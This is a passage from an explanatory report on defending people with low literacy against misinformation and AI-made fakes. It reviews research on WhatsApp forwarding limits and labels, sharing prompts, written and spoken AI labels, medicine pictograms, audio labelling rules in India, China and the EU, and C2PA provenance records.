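Most of the defences in earlier sections require the person who gets a message to remember a lesson, listen to a correction or find somebody to ask. A forwarding limit requires nothing of her. It works the same way whatever her education, and it can't wear off after three weeks as tips and lessons do. Unlike turning off media downloads, it doesn't depend on the user's choice. It also helps people who have no phone, because a neighbour can't pass on a rumour that never reached his phone.

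WhatsApp also labels forwarded messages. Its *How to prevent the spread of misinformation* explains that "Forwarded" means someone other than the sender wrote the message. The "Forwarded many times" label has a double arrow. When WhatsApp introduced the double arrow, BuzzFeed News' *WhatsApp Is Now Letting Users Know When A Message Has Been Forwarded* described it as a way to help people know what they were looking at.

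None of the studies here tested whether people who can't read understand the double arrow. It is a picture, which helps, but nothing about two arrows suggests doubt. Someone who hasn't had it explained might take it for decoration or for a sign that the message is popular, and popular messages can seem more believable. WABetaInfo warned even its readers, who follow the app closely, that frequent forwarding doesn't confirm that a message is real.

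Even people who understand the mark learn little from it about whether a message is true. Judging by the Uttar Pradesh sample, people who distrusted every message with two arrows would reject mostly harmless ones. It would be worse to trust every message without the arrows, because so many copies of viral content in the Brazilian groups had lost them.

The single arrow may be more useful to people who judge a message by its sender. Krittika, the villager who felt safe because only her contacts had her number, trusted whoever sent her a message, even though someone else may have made it. The arrow would show her that her cousin passed a video on but didn't make it. A teacher could explain this in a sentence and show it on a phone, without any reading. A trial could play people the same voice note with and without the arrow, before and after that explanation, and record who can read. The arrow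 wouldn't help against a clone of the cousin's voice, which would arrive as a new message with no arrow.

### The cost to useful messages

WhatsApp concedes that much forwarding does good. People pass on health advice, prayers and jokes, and in 2020 they used the app to organise public support for health workers. Forwarding limits slow all of this, as well as corrections.

The worked example suggests that the limit could do more harm than an equal slowdown of all messages would. One member in 200 might forward a clinic's notice about vaccination day, while one in 50 might forward a rumour that vaccines make girls infertile. The one-chat limit cuts forwarding of both by the same proportion, but only the less exciting notice falls below the break-even point and stops spreading. Whether real notices and rumours differ in this way is a guess, although the Uttar Pradesh figures give it some support.

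People with useful information can get around forwarding limits. A health worker can record a notice herself and send it as a new message to the groups she belongs to, and her colleague in the next village can do the same, so neither depends on strangers forwarding it. Organisations can also send messages directly. In 2020, the World Health Organization and more than 20 national health ministries sent hundreds of millions of messages to people who had asked for information. A person who can't type would need a way to ask by voice. For urgent warnings, radio reaches all its listeners at once and has no forwarding limit.

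Some complaints about the limits deserve less sympathy. Daniels describes Brazilian politicians who promised during the 2018 campaign to fight for a limit of 200 chats instead of 20, though others wanted it lowered. Candidates who want supporters to spread their messages widely have a weaker case than a nurse with a flood warning, and a higher limit would also have helped people who spread falsehoods about those candidates.

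A more selective limit would avoid much of the harm. Melo, Vieira and colleagues proposed that WhatsApp temporarily restrict forwarding for suspect users and content, especially during elections. In their simulations, after around 50 rounds, enough people had received a message for it to be identified, but many hadn't yet begun to spread it. Switching off forwarding for that item would not affect the vaccination notice. But WhatsApp can't read encrypted messages, so phones would have to compare what people send with a list of known fakes, and somebody would have to decide what goes on the list. A government could use such a list to suppress a genuine recording that embarrassed it. The comparison would also have to recognise a voice note that AI has reworded and spoken again in another voice.

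## Does other friction on platforms help?

Platforms can also make people tap before a video or voice note opens, or ask them a question before they share something. In trials in Brazil, India and South Africa, people who avoided media on WhatsApp saw fewer false rumours but were no better at judging whether rumours were true. In other trials, asking people a question before they shared something slightly reduced the number of false posts they said they would share. These trials used general rumours and headlines rather than synthetic media, and most participants could probably read.

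### WhatsApp without pictures or sound

WhatsApp users can turn off automatic downloads so that media open only when tapped. Ventura, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation Beyond Traditional Feeds*, used this setting to test friction before Brazil's 2022 presidential election. They recruited more than 700 WhatsApp users and randomly chose some to turn off automatic downloads for three weeks. They also told this group not to tap on any media and monitored whether they complied. The trial therefore tested the effect of going without media, a much bigger change than a short delay.

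A few days after the election, the people who had avoided media recalled 0.38 standard deviations fewer of the false rumours that had circulated. If recall follows a bell curve, the average person in that group recalled fewer false rumours than about 65% of the others. They also recalled less true news, though that drop was considerably smaller.

On average, avoiding media made people no better at judging whether the rumours were true. Those who had been getting political content several times a day did improve, but those who had rarely got any became worse, possibly because they lost the little real news that used to reach them. People with low literacy may be more like this second group if they use WhatsApp mainly for family messages, but that is a guess, and results for parts of a 700-person sample are not very reliable.

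In their preprint *Reducing Social Media Usage During Elections*, Majumdar, Ventura and colleagues (2025) ran a larger version before the 2024 elections in India, South Africa and Brazil. They enrolled 2,426 people, and 2,220 finished. For four weeks, one group avoided media and another limited its time on WhatsApp. The limit was ten minutes a day according to the preprint, but five according to the researchers' slides. The comparison group changed its behaviour for only three days.

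| | Brazil, 2022 | India, South Africa and Brazil, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| False rumours recalled | Fewer | Fewer |
| True news recalled | Less | Less |
| Accuracy of beliefs | No change | No change |
| Political polarisation | No change | No change |
| Well-being | No change | Better |

In 2024, participants also saw less uncivil political discussion. They felt happier and less anxious, particularly if they replaced WhatsApp with offline activities. The trials ran online, which probably excluded most people who can't read.

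### Why beliefs stayed the same

Experiments that change what people see often leave their political attitudes unchanged. Majumdar and colleagues list examples in which people left Facebook or Instagram, saw posts in chronological order, or took a two-week break from news.

One reason may be how surveys measure belief. In the 2024 trials, the researchers showed everyone eight headlines, four of them false, and asked whether they had seen each one and whether it was true. People who had never heard a rumour therefore had to judge it after first hearing it in the survey. In a hypothetical example, a rumour normally reaches 400 of every 1,000 voters, but only 300 of every 1,000 who avoid media. If three in ten people find it believable, whether they hear it on WhatsApp or from an interviewer, the survey would find the same rate of belief in both groups.

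| | Normal use | Media avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Heard the rumour on WhatsApp | 400 | 300 |
| Believed it before the survey | 120 | 90 |
| Believe it when the survey asks | 300 | 300 |

In this example, avoiding media prevented 30 false beliefs, but the survey shows no effect. Less exposure can therefore help even when survey answers don't change. The real trials may not have prevented any false beliefs, though, because people may also have heard the rumours elsewhere.

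The trials were also short. Three or four weeks before an election, many voters have already made up their minds about the candidates, and a rumour that fits their opinion will sound plausible even if they have never heard it. People who avoided media also missed true news that might have helped them judge the rumours. A longer trial might show more, and Rathje, Asimovic and colleagues have planned a 23-country experiment on cutting social media use, described in *Testing the causal impact of social media usage around the globe*.

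How much reducing exposure helps depends on the fake. A voice clone begging for money can do its harm within minutes, so friction that keeps people from hearing it prevents that harm. A deepfake of a politician may only confirm what a voter has believed for years, in which case one fewer viewing makes little difference. Trials of friction should therefore measure money lost to fraud as well as beliefs, but the WhatsApp trials did not measure fraud losses.

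### A question before sharing

Friction on sharing is usually a question about accuracy. Arechar, Allen and colleagues, in *Understanding and combatting misinformation across 16 countries on six continents*, tested one with 34,286 social media users, who each saw ten true and ten false headlines about COVID-19. Some rated the headlines' accuracy, while others said how likely they were to share them. In every country, people distinguished less between true and false headlines when deciding what to share than when judging accuracy. The researchers think people often share false stories because they aren't thinking about accuracy at that moment.

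A third group first rated the accuracy of one unrelated headline, to get them thinking about accuracy. This widened the gap between their willingness to share true and false headlines by 0.171 on the researchers' scale, mainly by making them less willing to share false ones. A fourth group saw four short tips on spotting false news, which widened the gap by 0.076.

The question gives people no new information, so it can help only if they can already tell that something is false. It reduced sharing most for headlines that looked least accurate, and Arechar and colleagues conclude that it is unlikely to help with false claims that people widely believe. So it would probably do little to help people like the villagers in rural Uttar Pradesh, who believed most headlines, or to stop people sharing a convincing deepfake.

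The researchers found little sign that the effect depended on the participant characteristics they recorded, which included having a college degree. However, participants in some countries were better educated than the general population, and all participants had to read 20 headlines.

*Battling the Coronavirus 'Infodemic' Among Social Media Users in Kenya and Nigeria* (Offer-Westort, Rosenzweig and Athey, 2022) examined a similar question on Facebook Messenger. The table shows results for the 10,531 people in the main stage. The first row gives the percentage of posts people said they would share, and the other rows give the change in percentage points.

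| | False posts | True posts |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 46.6% | 67.9% |
| Question about accuracy | −2.3 | +0.8 |
| Ten tips | −2.0 | +0.5 |
| Fact-check warning on false posts | −0.6 | +0.1 |
| Related articles beside false posts | +0.8 | −1.0 |

Only the 2.3-point drop, which amounts to 4.9% fewer false posts, was clearly more than chance. An earlier account of the trial reported a 7.5% effect for the tips, but these figures imply an effect of about 4%, which could be due to chance.

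A 4.9% cut is small, but it could add up as a message passes from person to person. In the earlier example of a frightening rumour under WhatsApp's one-chat limit, each spreader created 2.08 new spreaders. Cutting forwarding by 4.9% lowers that to 1.98. The rumour would still grow, but the tenth round would have about 40% fewer new spreaders. This assumes that everyone sees the question and that its effect doesn't fade with repetition. The trial measured only intentions, so it also assumes that people do what they said they would.

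The effect may also be weaker in private chats, where people who mainly use WhatsApp do most of their sharing. The question clearly reduced people's willingness to share false posts on their public Facebook timeline, by 2.5 points. The drop for private messages was 1.8 points, which could be due to chance. People may worry more about their reputation when they post in public.

The evidence on people with weaker skills is mixed. Among those with below-average digital literacy, the question cut false sharing by 3.1 points, compared with 1.4 among the rest, though this difference could be due to chance. The researchers also used the first stage of the trial to predict who would do better with the tips. This group, about a fifth of participants, tended to be less digitally literate. Within it, people who got the tips said they would share 49% of false posts, compared with 55.5% among those who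 got the question. Some people may need to learn what to look for before a reminder can help them.

None of this evidence covers people who can't read. On a ten-step scale of schooling, the average participant in both countries had gone beyond secondary school, while the national averages were closer to "some secondary school".

*How can we combat online misinformation?* (2022) reviews the evidence on how well such questions work, including a pooled analysis of 20 experiments with 26,863 people, and notes that critics have contested the findings. Some also worry that cheap prompts will weaken support for more expensive measures. The review groups accuracy questions with screens that only slow people down, but these may work differently. The two trials above tested only the question, so they can't show what a plain "are you sure?" screen would do.

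### Friction on a voice-only network

The closest evidence for people who read little comes from Baang, a Pakistani phone service that works like a social network without any text. Callers press keys to record posts and to listen to, comment on or share other people's posts. *Baang* (2018) reports that the service attracted 10,721 users in eight months, 69% of them blind.

*The spread of (mis)information* (Hirshleifer, Naseem and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in the summer of 2020 that assigned the service's 3,698 users to different versions of it. In the usual version, posts appeared at once, and users could flag any they thought were false. In the other two, a moderator listened to every post first, which delayed it. One of these versions blocked false posts about COVID-19, and the other played a recorded rebuttal right after each false post about COVID-19. The users had less schooling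 than those in most of the other trials. In a later survey, 47% had less than ten years of schooling, though the researchers didn't test their reading.

The two moderated versions had 19% fewer users a day, and those who called spent 26% less time on the service. Each person also heard about 20 seconds less of Baang's official COVID-19 advice over the two months. Blocking false posts reduced each person's exposure to false content by only about seven seconds, because there was little of it to begin with.

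Hirshleifer and colleagues conclude that the moderation did more harm than good in this setting. Their conclusion depends on counting a second of good advice as equal to a second of falsehood, but a false cure that someone tries could easily matter more. Some of the lost listening was also probably repetition, because Baang had only six and a half minutes of official recordings, which never changed. The researchers also say that moderating posts in advance makes more sense where people hear more falsehoods than good information.

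The delay may have driven some people away. Among those who posted, use dropped mostly after their first post, when they would have noticed the delay. Blocking false posts may also have made the service less entertaining, since people in the usual version stayed on longer after hearing a false post than after a similar post without falsehoods. Users flagged 459 posts as misinformation, but the moderators judged that none of them was, so leaving moderation to users would not have solved the problem.

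The rebuttals are the nearest thing here to a spoken prompt. People typically moved on from an ordinary post within three seconds but listened to a rebuttal for nearly 15. The trial didn't measure what people believed, so it can't show whether the rebuttals changed anyone's mind.

### When the prompt is a screen of text

A person who can't read a prompt sees some writing and two buttons. She may learn from a relative which button sends the message and press it every time, so the prompt delays her by a second without making her think. Or she may give up on sharing, which would stop a nurse's voice note as well as a fake. Neither response makes her better at choosing what to share.

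In *Exploring Lightweight Interventions at Posting Time to Reduce the Sharing of Misinformation* (2021), some participants had to judge a headline's accuracy and explain why, either by choosing from a list of reasons or by writing their own. Both ways of answering would be hard for people who struggle to read.

Friction on opening media is also harder on people who can't read. A person who can read still has text messages after three weeks of avoiding pictures, video and audio, but a person who can't would have almost nothing left on WhatsApp. The rule in the Brazilian trial would have stopped a mother who can't read from hearing her daughter's voice notes. Turning off automatic downloads is much milder, because she can still tap to hear them, and it saves money if she pays for data by the megabyte. But participants in the trials were told not to tap, so the results don't show whether the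 milder version reduces exposure to rumours.

A platform could spare family messages by adding the extra tap only to forwarded media and messages from unknown numbers. WhatsApp could identify forwards with its forwarding counter. A voice note the daughter records herself would open as usual, but a clone of her voice from an unknown number would need the extra tap. Someone would have to explain the tap to the mother, because it wouldn't tell her that anything was wrong. The tap also wouldn't help if a scammer had taken over the daughter's account.

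Spoken prompts are a promising alternative, but none of these trials tested one. Low-paid workers in Pakistan who helped Sohail and colleagues design tools against misinformation consistently rejected text-only designs and considered voice essential. They also preferred a verdict with detailed reasons to a bare label, which suggests that they would find a simple question unsatisfying. But preferences are a poor guide to what works. In the 16-country experiment, participants rated the tips as more helpful than the question, even though the question had about twice the effect.

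People answer recorded questions by phone. *Learnings from Technological Interventions in a Low Resource Language* (2022) describes Learn2Earn, which gave callers free airtime for answering multiple-choice questions about a recorded message. In rural India, it grew from 17 users to 17,000 farmers in 45 days with a message about land rights. The airtime probably explains much of this growth, and a platform is unlikely to pay people to think before they forward.

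A trial could recruit people who already use voice notes and record whether each of them can read. When someone in the first group forwards a clip, the phone would play a question in their language, asking whether they know the clip is true, and show one picture for sending and another for stopping. A second group would get a silent pause of the same length, and a third would get nothing. Comparing the first two groups would show whether the question has any effect beyond that of the delay. The clips should include both genuine and AI-made recordings.

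A spoken question would also be more socially awkward than a written one, because many people share phones or listen in company. The uncle who sent a message might be in the room when the phone plays a question about whether it is true. Some people might be glad of the excuse not to forward it, while others would turn the sound off.

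## Can AI labels work for people who cannot read them?

A written AI label doesn't help people who can't read it unless someone reads it to them or they have learned to recognise its shape. A symbol, a spoken notice or a cover over the clip could mark AI-made content without text. India, China and the EU now have rules on marking such content that extend to sound. Researchers have mostly tested written labels, on people who read well. Those labels reduced belief in AI-made fakes only slightly, and in one experiment they increased belief in other false posts.

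### Where a written label fails

Suppose a faked clip of a health minister is labeled "Made with AI" in small letters, and the woman watching it can't read. For the label to work, she has to get through five steps.

| Step | What has to happen | Does low literacy get in the way? |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | She sees the label | Somewhat, since it is one more bit of writing on a busy screen |
| Decoding | She turns the letters into words | Yes, completely |
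| Understanding | She knows what the words imply about the clip | Often, even if someone reads them out |
| Believing | She trusts whoever attached the label | Probably no more than for others |
| Acting | She discounts the clip and doesn't pass it on | Probably no more than for others |

People who cannot read cannot use a text label, and neither can people who read only a different language. Dowse, Okeyo and colleagues (2023), in *Pharmaceutical indication pictograms for low literacy viewers*, interviewed 90 adults in a poor, largely rural province of South Africa. Of these, 82 said they could read isiXhosa, their home language, and 65 said they could read English. By these reports, at least 17 people who could read isiXhosa would be unable to read an English label.

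Reading an AI label aloud to someone who cannot read it may not be enough. Most of the Indian phone users in the 2021 interviews had never heard of deepfakes. The term "AI" may be better known now, but a person can know it and still not understand that a minister shown speaking in a labeled video never said those words.

There is little direct evidence that written AI labels fail people who can't read, because none of the label experiments set out to recruit them. The closest support comes from a study of phone menus, *Designing mobile interfaces for novice and low-literacy users* (2011), in which Indrani Medhi and colleagues found that people with low literacy could not use text menus when they first encountered them, and strongly preferred designs without text. Labels pose a further problem, because someone who can't read a menu knows that she is stuck, but she can watch a whole clip without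 realising that it carried a warning.

People who can't read learn to recognise logos and buttons by sight. A label with a consistent shape and position might become familiar in the same way, but the platforms' labels vary too much. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, compared the AI labels on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in August 2026 and found that they differed in wording, type and placement. Instagram and YouTube put some of their labels only in a post's description, one or two taps away.

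### What labels do for people who can read them

Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, ran two online experiments with 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each person saw one social media post with an AI-made picture that journalists or fact-checkers had already found misleading. The post appeared either without a label or with a small banner under the picture. Some banners described how the picture was made, for example with AI. Others warned of harm, for example that the picture could mislead people.

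Every banner lowered belief in the post's claim. In the first experiment, "AI-generated" lowered it by 0.14 standard deviations, "False" by 0.23 and "Manipulated" by 0.27. In the second, a banner that mentioned both AI and the risk of being misled lowered belief by 0.34, which would make the average person who saw it more sceptical than about 63% of those who saw no banner. But banners that mentioned only AI, as those on several large platforms do, had no detectable effect on whether people said they would share the post.

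Platforms have a practical reason to prefer the label "AI-generated". Software can attach it to millions of posts, while a person has to judge whether each one is misleading. For a viewer who wants to know whether a minister really said something, that judgment is more useful than knowing how the post was made.

Some participants said they missed the banner at first, although they saw only one post. People scrolling through a feed would presumably miss it more often. Responses varied little with participants' digital literacy, so people who can read but have weaker phone skills may benefit about as much as others. The experiments can't show whether labels help people tell true posts from false ones, because every post was misleading.

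The wording of a label affects how people interpret it. Eastwood's *How should AI-generated content be labeled?* describes a survey of more than 5,100 people in the United States, Mexico, Brazil, India and China. Each person was given one of nine terms, read 20 descriptions of content and chose the ones the term fitted. People linked "AI generated" and "AI manipulated" with content made using AI, and "deepfake" and "manipulated" with misleading content, however it was made. Chinese speakers linked their word for "artificial" with human involvement, while the English, Spanish and Portuguese words suggested automation.

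Education made little difference to these answers, which is encouraging. But all respondents had to read the descriptions, and the survey used only four languages for five countries. Indian respondents probably answered in English, which few villagers could do. A spoken label in Hindi or Bengali would need to be tested in a separate survey, with interviewers describing the content aloud.

*Labeling Synthetic Content* (Gamage, Sewwandi and colleagues, 2025) tested ten label designs that differed in wording, icon, colour, position and detail. The 911 participants came from an online panel, and the researchers didn't record their education. Each person judged eight pictures, four genuine and four that AI had made or altered. Each person outside the comparison group saw one label design on all eight.

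All ten label designs made people more likely to believe that a picture was AI-made. The most effective, "Made with AI" at the bottom of the picture, raised that belief by about 0.45 standard deviations. Half the pictures were genuine, so the labels also misled people. One participant wrote that photos they had thought weren't AI "actually were AI". The labels had no detectable effect on whether people would like, comment on or share a picture.

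The results give little support to the idea that an icon or a strong colour can replace words. All ten designs included wording. "Made with AI" worked about as well without an icon as it did with the cluster of diamonds that many apps use for AI, though the comparison is rough because the label's position also differed. One design used the "CR" symbol of Content Credentials, an industry scheme for recording where a file came from. Participants trusted it more than the others, but some said they couldn't tell what the symbol meant until they read the details. Gamage and colleagues write that the red "Deepfake" warning was the least trusted, but in their data it averaged 3.2 out of 5, in the middle of the ten designs.

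Adding detail doesn't seem to make a label more persuasive. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions*, showed 105 university students labels of three lengths. The students rated the longest label as the clearest, but it changed neither how believable they found the pictures nor whether they would share them. If people who cannot read respond as these students did, a spoken label would not need to be long.

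A fake still has some influence on people who have read and believed a warning about it. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed Americans a video in which a fictional local official seemed to admit taking a bribe. Participants then rated his guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty).

| What people saw | Average rating of guilt |
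|---|---|
| A version with noise over the confession | −0.29 |
| The deepfake, no warning | 2.14 |
| The deepfake, after a warning that it was fake | 0.62 |
| The genuine video, no warning | 2.18 |
| The genuine video, after a general warning that deepfakes exist | 1.49 |

The specific warning removed about 60% of the deepfake's effect. The video swayed even people who said they knew it was fake. Clark and Lewandowsky point out that the official was invented, so some people may have treated the video as part of the story they were meant to judge. These five groups were also small, with 34 to 48 people each. In the last row, a general reminder about deepfakes weakened the effect of a genuine recording of a confession, which is relevant to the liar's dividend.

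Warnings depend mainly on trust in whoever issues them. According to *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, a warning doesn't help people find the flaws for themselves, so they may dismiss it if they think the source is politically biased. People who can't read also have to trust whoever issues the warning, and are perhaps more used to doing so, since they already rely on others to tell them what writing contains.

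### Posts without a label

Once some posts carry a warning, people may assume that the others have passed a check. Psychologists call this the implied truth effect. It is a particular worry with AI labels because most fakes are made without AI and would never get one.

*Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images* (Höltervennhoff, Schwedes and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on AI labels with 1,354 people in the United States and the EU. About 60% had a degree, and only 19 had left school by tenth grade. Each person judged 24 posts. Half had AI-made pictures and half had human-made ones, and half of each kind made a false claim. One group saw no labels. In the other groups, the AI-made pictures carried an "AI-generated" label, though for some people a third of the posts were marked wrongly.

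The labels raised the share of people who recognised false posts with AI pictures as false from 82.1% to 84.9%. But people became worse at recognising false posts with human-made pictures, and they believed fewer of the true posts with AI pictures. Overall, the labels lowered discernment slightly. People accepted 43% of true claims and 28% of false ones without labels, and 41% and 28% with them, so the gap fell from 15 points to 13.

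Höltervennhoff and colleagues offer the implied truth effect, in which people read a missing label as approval, as one explanation for the results for human-made pictures. Another is that the labels made people watch for AI and forget about old photos with false captions. If the first explanation is right, a teacher can tell people that a missing label means nothing. If the second is right, the remedy may be fewer labels.

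A rough calculation suggests that AI labels could increase belief in falsehoods where most fakes are cheapfakes. In the experiment, people accepted 28% of false claims with or without labels. Labels reduced belief in false claims with AI pictures by 2.8 points, so they probably increased belief in those with human-made pictures by about as much. In Bangladesh's 2026 election, about 12% of the false items that fact-checkers recorded were AI-made. At that share, for every 100 false items, labels would lead a viewer to believe about 0.3 fewer of the AI-made ones and 2.5 more of the others, a net increase of about two. The increase could well be smaller in practice, because half the posts in the experiment had AI pictures, which made a missing label stand out more than it would in a feed with few labels.

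A viewer who doesn't understand AI labels can't take a missing label as evidence that a clip is real, so illiteracy gives her some accidental protection. She loses that protection once she learns what the label means. Any lesson about labels therefore has to explain that a clip without one may also be false.

Labelling human-made content as well as AI-made content might avoid the problem. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment that marked both kinds of face, and suggests that this could make unmarked content less ambiguous. But labelling human-made content would be dangerous with cheapfakes. According to Höltervennhoff and colleagues, YouTube displays "Captured with a camera" on some videos whose origin it can confirm. That notice would be accurate on footage of an old flood even if a new caption placed the flood in the wrong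 country, and viewers might take the notice as support for the caption.

### Pictures have to be taught

Medicine packets raise the same problem as AI labels, since a patient who can't read the instructions may take the wrong dose. Pharmacists have tried adding pictograms, simple drawings that stand for an instruction or a symptom. Ros Dowse and Martina Ehlers tested these in *Medicine labels incorporating pictograms* (2005), a randomised trial with 87 Xhosa patients taking a short course of antibiotics. Patients whose labels had both text and pictograms took an average of 90% of their medicine as directed, compared with 72% for patients whose labels had only text.

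That large gain depended on good drawings, and drawings that seem obvious to the designer often fail. In the later South African study, Dowse and colleagues showed people ten redesigned pictograms and asked what each one meant. Eight of the ten met a common international standard, which requires at least two-thirds of people to understand a symbol. The table shows five of the pictograms, with results for an earlier version tested on 40 isiXhosa speakers. The two tests had different entry rules on schooling, so the comparison is loose.

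| Pictogram | Earlier version understood | Redesigned version understood | Redesigned version, people with the weakest health literacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vomiting | 88% | 93% | 86% |
| Fever | 18% | 86% | 71% |
| Heartburn | 45% | 71% | 54% |
| Dizziness | 20% | 54% | 36% |
| General body pain | 53% | 51% | 61% |

Health literacy is skill in understanding medical information. The last column covers only 28 people, who understood seven of the ten drawings on average, while people with adequate health literacy understood nine. People with more schooling also did better. *Health Literacy Level and Comprehension of Prescription and Nonprescription Drug Information* reports instead that health literacy made no difference but education did. In both studies, the drawings worked less well for people with less schooling, the people they are meant to help.

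Vomiting is easy to draw because anyone can see it happen, but dizziness is a feeling. The artist drew it as stars around the head, which people took for a headache, worry or a stroke. Some took lightning bolts, which were intended to show pain, as a sign of fever, shivering or tuberculosis. A misunderstood pictogram can be worse than none. In the other study, a drop of blood under a nose was meant to warn that the medicine may cause bleeding, but many people thought they should apply the medicine through the nose.

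Even the good scores came after a short lesson in which interviewers showed each person a drawing of a man clutching his stomach and helped them work out what it meant. *A Pilot Study to Evaluate Pharmaceutical Pictograms in a Multispecialty Hospital*, from Dehradun, India, argues that the value of pictograms depends on careful testing and on health workers who explain them aloud.

Findings about medicine packets are weak evidence for how well AI labels work. "A computer made this" is harder to draw than dizziness, because a good deepfake looks exactly like a real video. Patients also want to understand their packets and can ask a nurse or pharmacist, whereas people watching a funny clip have no particular reason to study a label in its corner, and the person who sent it may know no more than they do. Fraudsters can leave the AI label off a fake or add it to a genuine recording that embarrasses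 them, while nobody gains by misusing a medicine pictogram. Participants in Gamage and colleagues' experiment raised this risk, and some wondered whether the label they had seen was fake.

Current icons such as diamonds and sparkles are a poor starting point because they look like decoration, or even praise. WhatsApp's double arrow might similarly pass for a sign of popularity. People who know road signs would more easily recognise a red warning triangle as a caution, but it would also discourage people from trusting harmless AI pictures, and it wouldn't show what to be careful about.

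A new sign should be tested the way medicine pictograms are. Interviewers could check whether each person can read, show them a clip with the sign on it, and ask what the sign means. They could then give a one-minute explanation and ask again a month later. They should also record what people wrongly take the sign to mean, because a sign that two-thirds of people understand would still be a failure if the other third took it as a mark of approval.

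### A notice that people can hear

A spoken label does not require reading. A recorded sentence at the start of a voice note reaches everyone within earshot, including people who have no phone and are listening to a neighbour's. If a radio station plays the clip, its listeners also hear the spoken label, whereas they would not see a written one.

The evidence for spoken notices is indirect, since none of the label experiments above used one. In *Optimal audio-visual representations for illiterate users of computers* (2007), Medhi and colleagues showed health symptoms to more than 200 people who couldn't read, using formats including drawings, photographs, animation and video, each with and without a voice. The voice generally helped people understand faster, but combining sound and pictures sometimes confused them. A spoken notice over a politician's speech could also confuse people, so it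 should probably come before the speech, in an obviously different voice.

A spoken label also has to come at the start. On Baang, the Pakistani voice network, callers typically moved on from an ordinary post within three seconds, so most would miss a notice at the end. Three seconds is enough to say "A computer made this voice", which is more useful than "AI-generated" to a person who doesn't know the term. "The minister did not say this" would be more useful still, but software can't establish that, because an AI voice may be reading a statement the minister approved.

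A spoken disclosure doesn't have to destroy trust in honest content. Women in the Delhi trial shifted towards the corrections even though the presenter had told them she was artificial. But every version of the video had the same introduction, so the trial can't show whether the women would have believed her more without it. In Höltervennhoff and colleagues' experiment, labels reduced educated Westerners' belief in true claims with AI pictures. A health service has good reason to measure how disclosure affects trust before it uses AI presenters widely.

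Another option is to cover the whole clip. *Human or AI*, a report on a national survey by the Canadian policy institute The Dais, found that small AI labels had no meaningful effect on trust or sharing. The only label that significantly reduced exposure was a full-screen one that hid the content until the viewer removed it, and no social media platform used one. The Dais didn't test it on people who can't read, but it hides the clip whether or not the viewer can read the label, and someone who doesn't understand it may scroll past.

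Like a prompt before sharing, a cover over a clip would need speech and picture buttons to offer a real choice to viewers who cannot read. Because the cover interrupts everyone, a platform would have to reserve it for realistic clips of real people or events. If it also appeared on every AI-made birthday greeting, people would soon learn to ignore it.

### What the law requires for sound

Several governments now require AI labels, and they differ in how they treat audio.

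| Rules | Status | What people must be able to see | What people must be able to hear |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, draft of October 2025 | Replaced by the 2026 rules | A label covering at least 10% of the picture | A notice during the first 10% of the recording |
| India, 2026 rules | In force since 20 February 2026 | A prominent label, with no fixed size | A prominent notice at the start |
| China, 2025 measures | In force since 1 September 2025 | A prominent label on images and at the start of videos | A spoken notice or a rhythmic signal, at the start, the end or a suitable point in the middle |
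| EU, Article 50 of the AI Act | In force since 2 August 2026 | A clear disclosure on deepfakes | The same duty covers audio deepfakes, but the article doesn't fix the form |

India's draft rules would have required the notice to fill ten percent of an audio clip. That is one second of a ten-second voice note, barely long enough for a phrase, but six minutes of an hour-long speech. The final rules drop the percentage and put the notice at the start. For listeners who can't read, this works better than any of the other texts, as long as the notice is in a language they understand. The rules also require large platforms to ask users whether their uploads are synthetic and to check the answers by technical means.

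China's measures let companies choose between speech and a sound signal. The accompanying national standard sets the signal's rhythm as short, long, short, short, which is Morse code for "AI", but hardly any listener will know that. The signal works in every language and dialect, and people could learn it as they learn a ringtone, but someone would have to teach them what it means. Chinese companies may also give an unmarked file to a user who asks for one and accepts responsibility for labelling it.

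In the EU, whoever uses AI to make a deepfake must disclose it, and the company behind the tool must add marks that software can read. Rijsbosch and colleagues note that AI systems already on the market had four extra months to comply, until the start of December 2026. People acting in a purely personal capacity are exempt, so someone who clones a politician's voice to amuse friends doesn't have to label it. Under Article 50, disclosures must also meet accessibility requirements. These exist for disabled people, but a notice that a blind person can hear also helps someone who can't read.

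The first draft of the EU's voluntary code of practice on AI labels, which the European Commission published in December 2025, proposed a short, plain-language spoken notice at the start of audio deepfakes, repeated in longer recordings. For pictures and video, it proposed an icon made from the initials for artificial intelligence, which could vary by country, so Germans might see "KI" and the French "IA". People who can't read would have to recognise the initials by their shape, and a migrant would have to learn a new shape after moving to a country that uses different initials.

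Platforms leave many deepfakes unlabelled. Rijsbosch and colleagues collected posts on subjects such as war, floods and elections in late August 2026, and had experts examine a sample of 500. Only a third of the deepfakes the experts found carried a platform label, and the deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views. The experts judged each post as a viewer with low digital literacy might see it, which is a sensible way to decide what needs a label. But they looked at the pictures and used the sound only as supporting evidence, so the audit doesn't cover cloned voices over genuine footage.

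These rules help least in private chats. WhatsApp can't inspect an encrypted voice note to decide whether it needs a label, and a label that TikTok or YouTube shows on screen may be lost when someone saves the clip and forwards it. A spoken notice in the first three seconds of a recording would be forwarded with it, although anyone who wants to deceive listeners can cut those seconds off.

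## What can provenance data do if the viewer never looks at it?

Provenance data can help people who read little only if software or another person checks it and tells them the result, preferably aloud. But a clip can easily lose its provenance data on the way to a village WhatsApp group, and many fakes never had any. Tiplines can check a clip without it, but they often take days to answer. None of the tests of these systems measured whether the systems change what people with low literacy believe.

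### A signed record inside the file

The main standard for provenance data comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which has over 300 members. The standard's public name is Content Credentials, and its symbol is "CR". *C2PA Content Credentials Explained* (C2PA, 2025) describes how the record works. Suppose someone uses an AI tool that follows the standard to make a picture of a flooded village.

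1. The tool writes statements about the picture, including what it did, such as creating or editing the file.
2. It calculates a hash, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters the file's data even slightly. The hash ties the record to that one file.
3. It signs the record with a secret key and attaches a certificate, in which a recognised authority vouches for the owner of the key.
4. It puts the record inside the file or stores it elsewhere.
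5. Later, checking software recalculates the hash and compares the two. It also checks the signature and whether the authority is on C2PA's list of trusted ones.

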